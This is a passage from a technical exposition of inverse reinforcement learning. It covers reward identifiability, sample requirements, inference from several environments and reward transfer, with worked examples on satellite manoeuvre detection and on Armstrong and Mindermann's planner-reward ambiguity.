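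These experiments test whether a reward function can identify expert states and train a capable agent, not whether it is the expert's own reward. For BabyAI, the researchers counted only the last state of each expert run as a positive example, so a function could score perfectly by identifying finished tasks. Two functions could both score perfectly and still assign different rewards to states that appear in neither set of examples. A function with a perfect score also does not always train agents well. On a task that involves opening a matching door, agents succeeded 35% of the time when trained on the inferred reward and 79% of the time when trained on the true reward.

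A preference for short programs can only help choose between rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. Both rewards in the two-state table take about one line of code, so this preference would hardly distinguish them. If the agent's reward is complicated, the preference will favour a wrong one. The results still suggest that a language model's knowledge of what tasks usually look like can replace many demonstrations when the task is familiar.

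### Limited data

So far the observer has known the policy exactly. In practice, the observer has to estimate it from a finite record, and the equations for the reward then contain errors. If the agent chooses between two actions $N$ times and takes the better one with probability $p$, the typical error in the estimated difference between them is about

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)}} .$$

With $p = 0.8$, a hundred choices give the difference to within about $0.25\lambda$, and ten thousand give it to within $0.025\lambda$.

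The difference between two actions is much harder to measure when the agent rarely takes the worse one. An agent takes an action that is worse by $10\lambda$ only once for every 22,000 times it takes the better one, so measuring that difference to within $0.1\lambda$ would require about 2.2 million choices. If the agent makes a thousand choices and never takes the worse action, the observer can be 95% confident that the difference is at least $5.8\lambda$, but can't tell whether it is $10\lambda$ or $1{,}000\lambda$. The observer then has only a lower bound on the difference, as with an agent that never errs.

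An agent that errs too often is also uninformative, because its choices barely depend on the reward. According to the formula, the percentage error in the observer's estimate of a difference in worth is smallest when the difference is about $2.4\lambda$, where the agent takes the worse action about one time in twelve. The observer would need nearly a hundred times as many choices to estimate a difference of $10\lambda$ with the same percentage accuracy.

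Theorists have extended this kind of calculation to whole reward functions. For an agent that always acts optimally, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bounded the number of samples needed to estimate the entire set of compatible rewards. If each run lasts $H$ steps and the observer wants accuracy $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, the number must grow at least as fast as

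$$\frac{H^3 n k}{\epsilon^2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + n\right).$$

They also gave a method that achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and doubling the length of the runs takes eight times as many. The part that grows as $n^2k$ arises because the observer has to learn roughly that many transition probabilities in the environment.

Their observer can sample any action in any state. An observer with only a fixed batch of recorded behaviour depends on what that batch covers. For that case, *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) cites an upper bound of order $H^4 n^2 C^*/\epsilon^2$, where $C^*$ is larger when the batch covers the relevant states and actions poorly.

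Softmax agents allow tighter error bounds if the reward has few unknowns. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as speed or distance from a goal. In a known environment where each move has only one possible outcome, the squared error in the weights after $N$ demonstrations is of order $\lambda d/N$, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on that order. When outcomes are random, their upper and lower bounds no longer match, and they leave open whether any practical algorithm achieves the best possible rate.

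Their error measure gives little weight to changes in the reward that hardly affect behaviour. For a single repeated choice between two actions, it gives the formula above, including the very large errors for rare actions. They also assume that no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so the fast rate applies only after some restriction has removed the $n$ free numbers.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, keep the free numbers and choose the compatible reward with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often the agent visits it. This rule makes the target unique, but the target need not be the agent's own reward.

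They also allow the states to form a continuous space, where the amount of data needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions. If the worth of each action has two bounded derivatives, making the squared error ten times smaller takes about 18 times as much data in one dimension and about 3,000 times as much in ten. Their lower bound grows at essentially the same rate, even if the observer knows the shaping term in advance.

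The weighting makes these guarantees less reassuring for rare actions. If the estimated reward for the action that the agent takes once in 22,000 choices is wrong by $10\lambda$, the weighted squared error rises by only about $0.0045\lambda^2$. An estimate can therefore satisfy a strict guarantee and still be badly wrong about the reward for a rare action.

### Which ambiguities matter

Whether the missing numbers matter depends on what the observer wants to do with the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, classify sources of data by which changes to a reward leave the data the same, and uses of a reward by which changes leave the result the same. A source is good enough for a use if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same.

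By this standard, a softmax policy is enough to find the best policy in the same environment. Shaping adds the same amount to the total reward of every policy from a given starting state, so all the compatible rewards rank the policies identically. In the two-state example, the best policy under every compatible reward is to always switch from state 1 and always stay in state 2. The agent does each only 80% of the time, so an observer can learn from it how to earn more reward than it does.

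The data may also be an evaluator's choices between short stretches of behaviour, made with softmax probabilities that favour the better stretch. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible move, because the evaluator can compare a single move with an empty stretch, which is worth zero. If the evaluator compares only complete runs, some reward shaping cannot be detected.

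A change in the environment is much more troublesome. Suppose the exit from state 1 jams, so that an agent that tries to switch stays there, but the rewards in the table still apply to each attempt. An agent with reward A behaves exactly as before, and switches from state 2 with probability 0.2. An agent with reward B, which behaved identically before the exit jammed, can now repeatedly collect the reward of 9.78 for trying to leave state 1. This outweighs the penalty of 10.61 for getting there, so the agent switches from state 2 with probability 0.9997.

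This doesn't contradict the result of Ng, Harada and Russell, who let the reward depend on where the agent lands as well as on what it does. If reward B were defined that way, a failed attempt to switch from state 1 would earn only 0.78, because the discounted potential of state 1 would be subtracted from its reward. The added and subtracted potentials would still cancel, and the agent would behave as it does under reward A. In the original environment, however, switching from state 1 never fails, so the observer has no evidence about the reward for a failed attempt.

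Skalse and colleagues prove that this freedom can be complete. Suppose rewards may depend on the state the agent reaches, and the outcome probabilities of some actions change. For each of those actions, the old behaviour is compatible with any expected reward under the new probabilities. If the probabilities change for every action in every state, then for any policy, some reward function compatible with the old behaviour makes that policy optimal in the new environment, even if the observer knows the old policy perfectly.

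## The same agent watched in several environments

Rewards A and B first produce different behaviour when the exit from state 1 jams. This is a problem for someone who had to predict the agent's behaviour beforehand, but someone who can watch the agent after the jam gains evidence they could not have got by watching longer in the old environment.

Suppose a softmax agent acts in $m$ environments with the same $n$ states and $k$ actions, and has the same reward function in all of them. The observer knows each environment, its discount factor, the temperature and the agent's policy there. The formula for the compatible rewards then applies once in each environment:

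$$f(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi_i(a|s) + v_i(s) - \gamma_i\,\mathbb{E}_i[v_i(s')], \qquad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

This gives $mnk$ equations. The unknowns are $nk$ rewards, which all the environments share, and $n$ values for each environment. One constant always stays free, so the count requires

$$mnk \;\ge\; nk + mn - 1 .$$

One environment falls short by $n-1$. Two environments meet the requirement whenever the agent has at least two actions, with $n(k-2)+1$ equations to spare.

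### When two environments are enough

To see whether two environments really determine the reward, suppose that $f$ and $f'$ both fit the two policies. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the differences between the values they imply in each environment. Subtracting the formula for $f$ from the formula for $f'$ gives $f' - f$ in two ways, which must agree for every state and action:

$$w_1(s) - \gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[w_1(s')] \;=\; w_2(s) - \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_2[w_2(s')] .$$

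Constant functions always solve these equations. If they are the only solutions, $f' - f$ is a constant, and the observer has determined the reward as precisely as behaviour allows. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of environments value-distinguishing. There are $nk$ equations for $2n$ unknowns, so a pair is value-distinguishing if its transition probabilities differ enough.

The simplest change is to keep the transitions and alter only the discount factor. The equations then become

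$$w_1(s) - w_2(s) = \mathbb{E}[g(s')], \qquad g = \gamma_1 w_1 - \gamma_2 w_2 .$$

The left side does not depend on the action, so $g$ must have the same expected value at the next state whatever the agent does. Suppose the actions differ enough in where they lead that only a constant $g = c$ meets this condition. Then $w_1 - w_2 = c$ as well, and solving the two equations gives $w_1 = c(1-\gamma_2)/(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)$, which is constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that this requirement on the actions is also necessary. The same requirement lets an observer identify a state-only reward in a single environment, so a second discount factor can replace the assumption that the reward does not depend on the action.

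Cao and colleagues tested the idea on a random environment with ten states and five actions. Their method first used only the policy at a discount factor of 0.95, and it found a reward that reproduced that policy almost exactly but was wrong. When they added the policy at a discount factor of 0.25, the method recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

In the two-state example, the policy at $\gamma = 0.9$ left a family of rewards, one for each choice of $v = (x, 0)$. Reward A has $x = 0$ and reward B has $x = 10$. If the discount factor changes to $\gamma'$, an agent with one of these rewards takes its preferred action in each state with odds of

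$$4\,e^{\,x(0.9-\gamma')} \text{ to } 1 .$$

At $\gamma' = 0.5$, an agent with reward A still takes the preferred actions 80% of the time. With reward B, the odds are $4e^4$, or about 218 to 1, so the agent takes them about 99.5% of the time. The observer can solve for $x$ from the odds in either state.

The log-odds change linearly with the discount factor, and $x$ is the negative of the slope. The error in $x$ is therefore the error in a slope calculated from two readings, $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma/|0.9-\gamma'|$, where $\sigma$ is the error in each log-odds. For an agent with reward A and 10,000 choices in one state at each discount factor, the error in $x$ is about 0.09 if the factors are 0.9 and 0.5, and about 3.5 if they are 0.9 and 0.89. Two nearly equal discount factors determine $x$ poorly, just as two sightings on consecutive nights determine an orbit poorly.

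An observer can rarely change an agent's discount factor directly, but can sometimes get the same effect by changing the environment. If every run has a 4/9 chance of ending after each step, and the agent knows this, a discount factor of 0.9 works like one of 0.5.

### Pairs that pass the count and fail

Definitions like Cao's are awkward to check by hand. Rolland and colleagues turn theirs into a calculation. Let $T^i_a$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The observer stacks the tables into one matrix with $2n$ columns and finds its *rank*, the number of columns that are independent of one another. Two environments identify the reward up to a constant exactly when

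$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1 .$$

The required rank is one less than $2n$ because the harmless constant remains undetermined. Each further drop in rank leaves one more number undetermined. For three environments the required rank is $3n-1$, and so on. In the two-state example, the original environment and the one with the jammed exit give a rank of 3, which is enough. Two copies of the same environment give a rank of only 2, which is too low.

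Less obvious pairs fail too. Suppose the observer raises the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.96 and gives the agent a 1 in 16 chance, on every step, of landing in a random state whatever it does. This changes both the discount factor and the transitions, and the count is satisfied. But the agent's choices now affect the next state only 15/16 of the time, and $0.96 \times 15/16 = 0.9$, so the two changes cancel. The agent's policy stays the same whatever its reward, and the rank is still 2.

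Rolland and colleagues give a three-state example in which changing only the discount factor doesn't reveal the agent's full reward. From any given state, both actions are equally likely to lead to state 3, so the agent's choice affects only the balance between states 1 and 2 on the next step. The rank is 4 instead of the required 5, and the two policies don't determine how the agent would behave at a third discount factor.

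Some ambiguities, such as the day-and-night robot's, remain however many environments the observer uses. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens with any *exogenous* variable, such as the weather, meaning one that changes independently of the agent's actions and of the other variables. Varying the weather between environments doesn't resolve the ambiguity, so the observer needs an environment in which the agent can affect the weather.

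Even a pair of environments that passes the rank test may be useless in practice. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes an agent that earns 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on where it goes. In the second, their only effect is that one action, available in the bad state, slightly raises the chance of staying there. The rank is 3 however slight this effect is, so the pair passes the test.

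Suppose a second agent has the opposite reward. If the effect is one percentage point, the temperature is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the first agent takes the unhelpful action 49.8% of the time and the second 50.2%. An observer would need roughly 50,000 choices to tell them apart with reasonable confidence, and with less data might easily infer the opposite of the true reward. The mistake would matter in a third environment, where the agent can either stay in the good state or visit the bad one and come back. There the first agent leaves the good state 34% of the time and the second 64%.

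Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with *principal angles*. For each environment, the reward changes that don't affect behaviour form a flat set, like a line or plane through a point. The angle between two environments' sets measures how differently those environments constrain the reward. A small angle causes the same problem as an orbit tilted by only 0.1°.

### The comparison with a moving Earth

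Gauss also relied on a change of viewpoint, because the Earth's motion supplied his sixth independent number. Each sighting added an unknown, the planet's distance, much as each environment adds $n$ unknown values. Both methods work because the new equations outnumber the new unknowns, and because the observer independently knows the Earth's position or the environment's transition probabilities.

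But the Earth moves by itself, so an astronomer only has to wait to see the planet from a new position. An agent's environment may never change unless somebody changes it. A more serious difference is that moving the observer does nothing to the planet, whereas a new environment affects the agent. All the equations above assume that the agent has the same reward function in every environment, and no law comparable to Newton's guarantees that.

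Spare equations offer a partial check on whether the reward stayed the same. The two-state example has one, which requires the odds at $\gamma' = 0.5$ to be the same in both states. If the agent took its preferred action 99.5% of the time in state 1 and 90% of the time in state 2, no single reward would fit. But the check can't detect a switch between two rewards that produce the same policy in the first environment. An agent that had reward A at the first discount factor and reward B at the second would produce exactly the same policies as an agent that had reward B throughout. More actions would give more spare equations, but those couldn't detect such a switch either.

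### Choosing environments for an agent that never errs

An agent that always takes the best action gives the observer inequalities instead of equations, so two environments are rarely enough. Amin and Singh show that a few well-chosen environments are enough if the observer can design the transitions freely. Their algorithm uses two actions and assumes that rewards depend only on the state.

It first finds the best and worst states by knockout tournament. The observer pairs the states and lets the agent either stay or move to the other state in the pair. An agent that stays in $s$ when it could move to $s'$ shows that $s$ is at least as good. One environment can hold all the contests in a round, and each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A second tournament finds the worst state.

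The observer then compares every other state with these two. In each remaining state, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the agent's choice shows whether the state is worth more or less than the gamble's value of $1-\alpha$. The observer adjusts $\alpha$ separately for each state and repeats the test. Each round halves the uncertainty about every reward.

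With 100 states, the observer needs seven rounds to find the best state, seven more to find the worst, and another seven to narrow each of the other 98 rewards to an interval of width 1/128. In general, the number of environments grows as $\log(n/\epsilon)$ for $n$ states and a precision of $\epsilon$. A policy with two actions carries at most one bit per state, and each round of gambles provides one bit about almost every reward. To match the 18 bits that Gauss had for each of his unknowns, the observer would need about 18 rounds of gambles.

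Nobody can build such environments for a mouse or a delivery robot. An experimenter may only be able to move the walls of a maze, but this still gives some information about the agent's rewards. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8, square $x$ is eleven steps away and square $y$ is four steps away. If the agent goes to $y$ and stays there, $y$ must be worth at least $0.8^7$ times as much as $x$, or about 21%.

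For a restricted set of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule. At each step, the experimenter chooses the environment that would remove the largest volume of compatible rewards if the agent's behaviour were as uninformative as possible. If the best possible strategy could remove a certain volume with $N$ environments, the greedy rule comes within $\epsilon$ of that volume with about $N\ln(V/\epsilon)$ environments, where $V$ is an upper bound on the starting volume.

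They tested an approximation of this rule on their 10-by-10 mazes, where a single maze had left a worst error above 5. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule reduced that error to 0.27 on average, while the better of two methods that picked mazes at random reduced it to 0.97. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after only 16 mazes. With an error of 0.27, it is possible to distinguish a square worth 1 from a worthless one, which may not be possible with an error of 0.97.

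### When someone else sets the tasks

Observers often cannot choose which situations arise. Amin and colleagues study a repeated version of the problem, in which a learner acts on a person's behalf in a series of tasks. Each task adds a known reward to the person's hidden reward, which stays the same throughout. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than $\epsilon$.

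If the learner may choose the tasks, it can vary the known rewards to see when they outweigh the hidden one, and the number of demonstrations grows only as $\log(1/\epsilon)$, however many states there are. If an adversary chooses them, the learner can keep an ellipsoid that contains every hidden reward still possible and act on the reward at its centre. Each mistake then supplies an inequality that rules out at least half of the ellipsoid. With $d$ unknown rewards, the learner makes at most

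$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

mistakes, however long the series of tasks. For ten unknowns and $\epsilon = 0.1$ that is about 1,065. The guarantee may be loose, since the best lower bound that Amin and colleagues prove grows only as $d\log(1/\epsilon)$.

The bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes, but not when it makes them. If the same task recurs a thousand times, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never err again, while learning nothing more about the hidden reward. It can still make a mistake when it meets an unfamiliar task, so a long record without mistakes is weak evidence that it has found the reward.

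### Transferring a reward to a new environment

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in one new environment may not need to identify the reward completely. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with the observed policies gives the right policy in the new environment if and only if watching the agent there would not rule out any of those rewards. A second rank calculation tests whether this condition holds.

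In a grid world with wind, the agent can't affect the wind, so the observer can't fully identify the reward, however many experts it watches. But after watching four experts under different wind patterns, the observer could train an optimal agent for new patterns. The unidentified part of the reward was only how much the agent liked each wind direction, which doesn't affect the best actions as long as the agent can't control the wind. A model of a firm's investment decisions gave a similar result. Its matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed for identification, but the inferred reward still transferred to a market with much larger random shocks.

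The choice of environment can greatly affect what an observer learns about an agent's reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds with the same reward features but different layouts. Even unlimited feedback in the first layout leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the second, while feedback in the second gives a reward that works in both.

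In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) apply this to softmax agents when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their method first tries each environment, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. They prove that the worst loss across the available environments eventually shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward those environments can reveal, and the number of environments affects only how long the first phase must last.

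They compared several learners on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner had 100 demonstrations, either from a set of ten training environments or from only one of them, and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss relative to the best policy, multiplied by 100. In the first type of training set, the environments all differ from one another to a similar degree, while in the second, some are nearly alike and others are very different.

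| Learner | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the behaviour seen in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Infers a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Infers a reward from all ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infers a reward from environments it chooses | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward inferred from one environment did worse in new environments than copying the behaviour, even though the usual argument for inferring rewards is that they transfer better. Choosing environments helped most when the set was uneven, because taking them in turn wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. The figures in the last row come from a version that skips the first phase, even though the proof requires it. This version did better than the full method.

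In another test with 100 mazes, the same version did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes whose goals were unreachable. An agent that wanders evenly around such a maze shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same to it.

In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) keep the environment fixed and pool data from many agents with different rewards. They assume that the rewards are mixtures of a few shared components, so one agent's behaviour can provide evidence about another's reward in states the other never visits. In their experiments, the inferred rewards transferred to modified environments with smaller losses than rewards inferred by the comparison methods.

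If none of the available environments tests some part of the reward, an observer cannot learn that part by choosing among them. Villin and colleagues prove a bound on the loss in a new environment that has two terms. The first shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second depends on how strongly behaviour in the new environment responds to the untested parts of the reward, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

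## A manoeuvring satellite: inferring a goal when the way of choosing is unknown

Every result about rewards so far has assumed that the observer knows how the agent chooses its actions. Satellites are a good case for dropping that assumption, because an observer can determine a satellite's orbit from tracking data and then use IRL to try to explain why the operator keeps changing it.

### From tracking data to a reward

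*Space Objects Maneuvering Detection and Prediction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Linares and Furfaro, 2017) divides the problem this way. The first half resembles Gauss's work. Software fits an orbit to sightings from the ground and predicts the next one. The differences between the predicted and measured angles are the *residuals*. While only known forces act on the satellite, the residuals stay within the range that measurement error allows. If the satellite has fired its thrusters since the last sighting, the residuals exceed that range, and a statistical test flags a manoeuvre. In a simulation, the test detected a burn that changed the satellite's speed by 1.5 metres per second.

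For the second half, they simulated a satellite in geostationary orbit, where it stays above roughly the same place on Earth. The satellite earned a reward for staying near its assigned slot, an extra reward for visiting two spots on opposite sides of it, and a penalty of 10 for each manoeuvre. They trained a reinforcement learning program to collect this reward and used its trajectories, with no measurement error, as the data.

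Their method, *feature matching*, treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features. They used 25, each a smooth bump centred on one point of a five-by-five grid around the slot. Let $w$ be the list of unknown weights, and let $\mu(\pi)$ be the list of discounted totals, one per feature, that a policy $\pi$ accumulates. The total reward of the policy is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If the satellite acts optimally, no rival policy can earn more:

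$$w\cdot\mu(\pi_{\text{observed}}) \;\ge\; w\cdot\mu(\pi_{\text{rival}}).$$

The algorithm looks for weights that satisfy this condition by the widest possible margin for a set of rival policies.

The 25 observed totals don't determine the 25 unknown weights, because each rival supplies only an inequality. Many sets of weights fit, and the margin rule picks one. The inferred reward peaked at only one of the two special spots, and Linares and Furfaro don't explain why it missed the other. Manoeuvres may have been penalised so heavily that a satellite at one spot had little reason to visit the other, so its path contained little evidence about that spot.

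The follow-up paper, *Space Objects Maneuvering Prediction via Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the strictly optimal agent with a continuous version of the softmax agent. Its features are squares and products of position, velocity and thrust, so the cost to be inferred is quadratic, like Kalman's. Many rules for choosing thrusts would reproduce the observed average of every feature. Of these, *maximum causal entropy* selects the one whose choices are least predictable from the satellite's path so far, and this rule has the softmax form. The algorithm adjusts the weights of the cost until the predicted averages match the observed ones.

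Each test used 100 simulated trajectories with random noise. In geostationary orbit, the inferred cost function differed from the true one by at most 0.04, and a satellite steered using it held its position much as the original had.

In a lower orbit, the largest difference was only 0.015, but this close match can't have come from the satellite's behaviour. The simulation allowed a burn only when the satellite was outside a 75 km box around its nominal orbit. In 24 hours it never drifted that far, so it never fired its thrusters. A satellite with a different cost function would have drifted along the same path.

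In both papers the satellite was optimal or nearly so because the researchers built it that way. Neither paper tests what happens when an operator chooses manoeuvres by some other rule.

### Satellites that may hide their purpose

Outsiders often can't see an operator's individual decisions. *Action-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Evaluating Satellite Similarity and Anomaly Detection* (Witman, Olson and colleagues, 2024) therefore infers rewards from positions alone. The method gives a high reward to the states that a satellite visits often and the transitions that it makes often, then compares these rewards across a simulated constellation to find unusual satellites. It found them about as well as a standard technique for comparing time series, and ran 15 to 20 times faster.

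The unusual satellites in this test differed from the others in mass by a factor of 1.25 to 5. Heavier satellites needed fewer manoeuvres to hold their station, so their inferred rewards differed even though their goal was the same. This difference in rewards is not a problem for detecting anomalies. Witman and colleagues note that the inferred reward need not correspond to the operator's motives, and that the operator may not have an explicit reward function.

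An operator who knows that others are watching also has a reason to mislead them. *Detecting Satellite Maneuver Intent Using Game Theory* (He, Brown and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game between a possible attacker, Red, and a defender, Blue. Red receives an order to attack at a time Blue does not know. Before the order, Red can make harmless manoeuvres that look threatening, so that Blue wastes its limited number of alerts. Afterwards, Red can make its approach look routine. According to the paper, Red probably does best to behave almost identically before and after the order. If Red's behaviour is exactly identical, no analysis of Blue's observations can reveal whether the order has come.

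Their practical test avoids modelling Red's choices. It calculates the shortest flight on which Red could reach Blue with a burn of at most 500 metres per second, first from Red's old orbit ($T_{\text{pre}}$) and then from its new one ($T_{\text{post}}$). The *intent score* is

$$\frac{T_{\text{pre}}}{T_{\text{pre}} + T_{\text{post}}} .$$

A score of 0.5 means the manoeuvre made no difference, and a score near 1 means it gave Red a much quicker route to Blue. He and colleagues tried the test on HTV-1, a Japanese cargo craft that flew to the International Space Station in 2009. Its last manoeuvres cut the time from 22 minutes to 1, for a score of 22/23, or 0.96. They count this as a success because the craft was approaching on purpose, but its purpose was to deliver supplies. The score measures opportunity, which depends on the laws of motion, so working out the purpose requires other evidence.

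### What supports each half

Astronomers had tested Newton's law so thoroughly before the first launch that nobody needs to test it again on each new satellite, and an unexpectedly large residual is good evidence of a burn. A behavioural model has no comparable record, and testing it on other operators would require knowing their rewards independently. Its failures are also harder to notice. A satellite that leaves its predicted orbit appears in the wrong place, but an observer can often explain an operator's departure from optimal behaviour by changing the inferred reward. For example, a burn that goes slightly wrong because of a software fault may look like a burn by an operator who wanted the satellite in a slightly different place.

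### One burn, several explanations

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann analyse this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, the rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy.

Suppose a satellite has drifted slightly east of its slot. It can burn west and return, wait, or burn east and drift further away. It burns west, and the table gives three of the many possible explanations.

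| Planner | Reward for burning west | Reward for waiting | Reward for burning east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Always burns towards the slot, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, which is the natural explanation, being at the slot is worth 1 to the operator and a burn uses fuel worth 0.2. In the second row, the operator hates having the satellite at its slot but always chooses the worst available action. In the third, the operator has no preferences and the burn is a fixed habit.

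Watching the satellite in new environments can't distinguish the first two rows, although it could distinguish reward A from reward B. If the sign of every reward is reversed and a minimising planner replaces the maximising one, the satellite behaves the same in every environment because the two changes cancel, just as $(-a)(-b) = ab$.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour isn't enough to identify the goal. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Adding two minus signs to a program for the first row gives a program for the second, so the two rows are almost equally complex.

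Explanations like the third row are always close to the simplest available. Running a planner on its reward produces a policy, so the shortest program for a policy can be only slightly longer than the shortest program for any planner and reward that produce it. A short addition turns the policy's program into a planner that ignores its reward. The total extra length is the same however complicated the agent is. An accurate account of a fallible agent may well be longer, because it also has to specify which of the agent's actions were mistakes.

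Part of this ambiguity is only a matter of labels, since control engineers routinely write programs that minimise a cost, and a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. Someone who only wants to predict the satellite's movements can use either of the first two rows. The choice matters for helping the operator, because a helper who believed the second row would push the satellite away from its slot.

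The division between planner and reward can also affect predictions. Suppose the satellite skips one correction in ten. The operator may be saving fuel, or a scheduling fault may be cancelling burns. If an engineer then fixes the scheduler, the satellite would go on skipping corrections under the first explanation but make every correction under the second.

### Adding assumptions or evidence

Most IRL methods exclude the second row by assuming that agents take better actions more often than worse ones. This is reasonable for satellites, since an operator who consistently worked against its own aims would soon run out of fuel or money. Armstrong and Mindermann don't object to such assumptions, but they argue that an observer has to bring them from outside, because the behaviour can be explained equally well without them. Assuming rough rationality rules out the perverse operator but leaves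 much of the problem unsolved, because an observer still can't tell whether a correction was skipped to save fuel or because of a fault.

An observer can also use evidence other than manoeuvres, such as the operator's public filings or the satellite's design. Formally, a filing is more behaviour, so the observer needs an assumption about when operators tell the truth. That assumption may be easier to check than a complete model of how operators choose, because the observer can compare past filings with what happened later.

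Astronomers once had a similar problem, because the motion of a small body around the Sun depends on the gravitational constant multiplied by the Sun's mass, and sightings alone can't determine either number. Henry Cavendish's 1798 experiment made it possible to separate them, because he measured the pull of lead balls that he could weigh. Similarly, an observer using IRL can study agents whose rewards they already know, learn how those agents choose, and apply that knowledge to other agents.

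*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews several attempts to improve behavioural models. Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps, but ran into significant practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues (2021) used models from psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, which shrink as the model improves. Learning the behavioural model from agents with known rewards seems the most promising reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, but it works only if the new agent chooses in the same way as the old ones. Cavendish had good reason to think that lead balls and the Sun obey the same law, but an observer has much less reason to think that two satellite operators, or a person and an AI system, choose in the same way.

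### Errors that do little harm

No behavioural model is exactly right, so Skalse and Abate ask which errors an observer can afford. Suppose the agent turns its reward $R$ into the policy $g(R)$, while the observer believes that agents choose according to a different model, $f$. The observer then settles on some reward $\hat R$ for which the believed model reproduces what the agent did:

$$f(\hat R) = g(R) .$$

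The error is harmless for finding the best policy if $\hat R$ and $R$ always have the same best policies.

By this standard, the popular *Boltzmann-rational* model is quite robust. A Boltzmann-rational agent is like the softmax agent, except that it values each action as if it would choose perfectly from then on. An observer who assumes this model will correctly identify the best policies as long as the real agent takes every action sometimes and, in every state, takes the best action most often. The other probabilities don't have to follow the exponential formula, so a satellite operator's mistakes could follow almost any pattern if the right manoeuvre remained the most common.

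The requirements are stricter if $\hat R$ must rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best ones. For Boltzmann-rational and softmax agents, the only harmless error is then a wrong temperature. The assumption that the agent always acts optimally is the most fragile of the three assumptions, because no error in it is harmless even when $\hat R$ only has to identify the best policies.

### A small error in the discount factor

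Other errors, however small, can make the inferred reward very wrong. Skalse and Abate measure how wrong it is with a distance between reward functions that ignores scale, potential shaping and other differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies. It runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, for rewards that rank them in opposite orders.

One of their theorems covers every behavioural model in which potential shaping leaves the policy unchanged, including the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and softmax models. Suppose the agent's discount factor is $\gamma_2$, the observer assumes a different value $\gamma_1$, and in at least one state the agent's choice affects where it goes next. Then for every $\epsilon < \tfrac12$, the observer has no guarantee that the inferred reward is within $\epsilon$ of the true one. This holds however close $\gamma_1$ is to $\gamma_2$,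 and for any discount factor $\gamma_3$ used to compare the rewards.

For example, suppose a satellite is either at its own slot or near a neighbouring satellite each week. Its operator is a softmax agent with a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The operator receives a reward of −1.39 for each week the satellite ends at its own slot and 0 for each week it ends near the neighbour, so it chooses to end the week near the neighbour 80% of the time.

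The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.89. As before, the observer can guess any value for each position and get a reward that reproduces the policy. In the table, the observer guesses 200 for the satellite's own slot and 0 for the position near the neighbour.

| Position and action | Probability | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own slot, stay | 0.2 | −1.39 | 20.39 |
| Own slot, move to neighbour | 0.8 | 0 | 199.78 |
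| Near neighbour, stay | 0.8 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Near neighbour, return | 0.2 | −1.39 | −179.61 |

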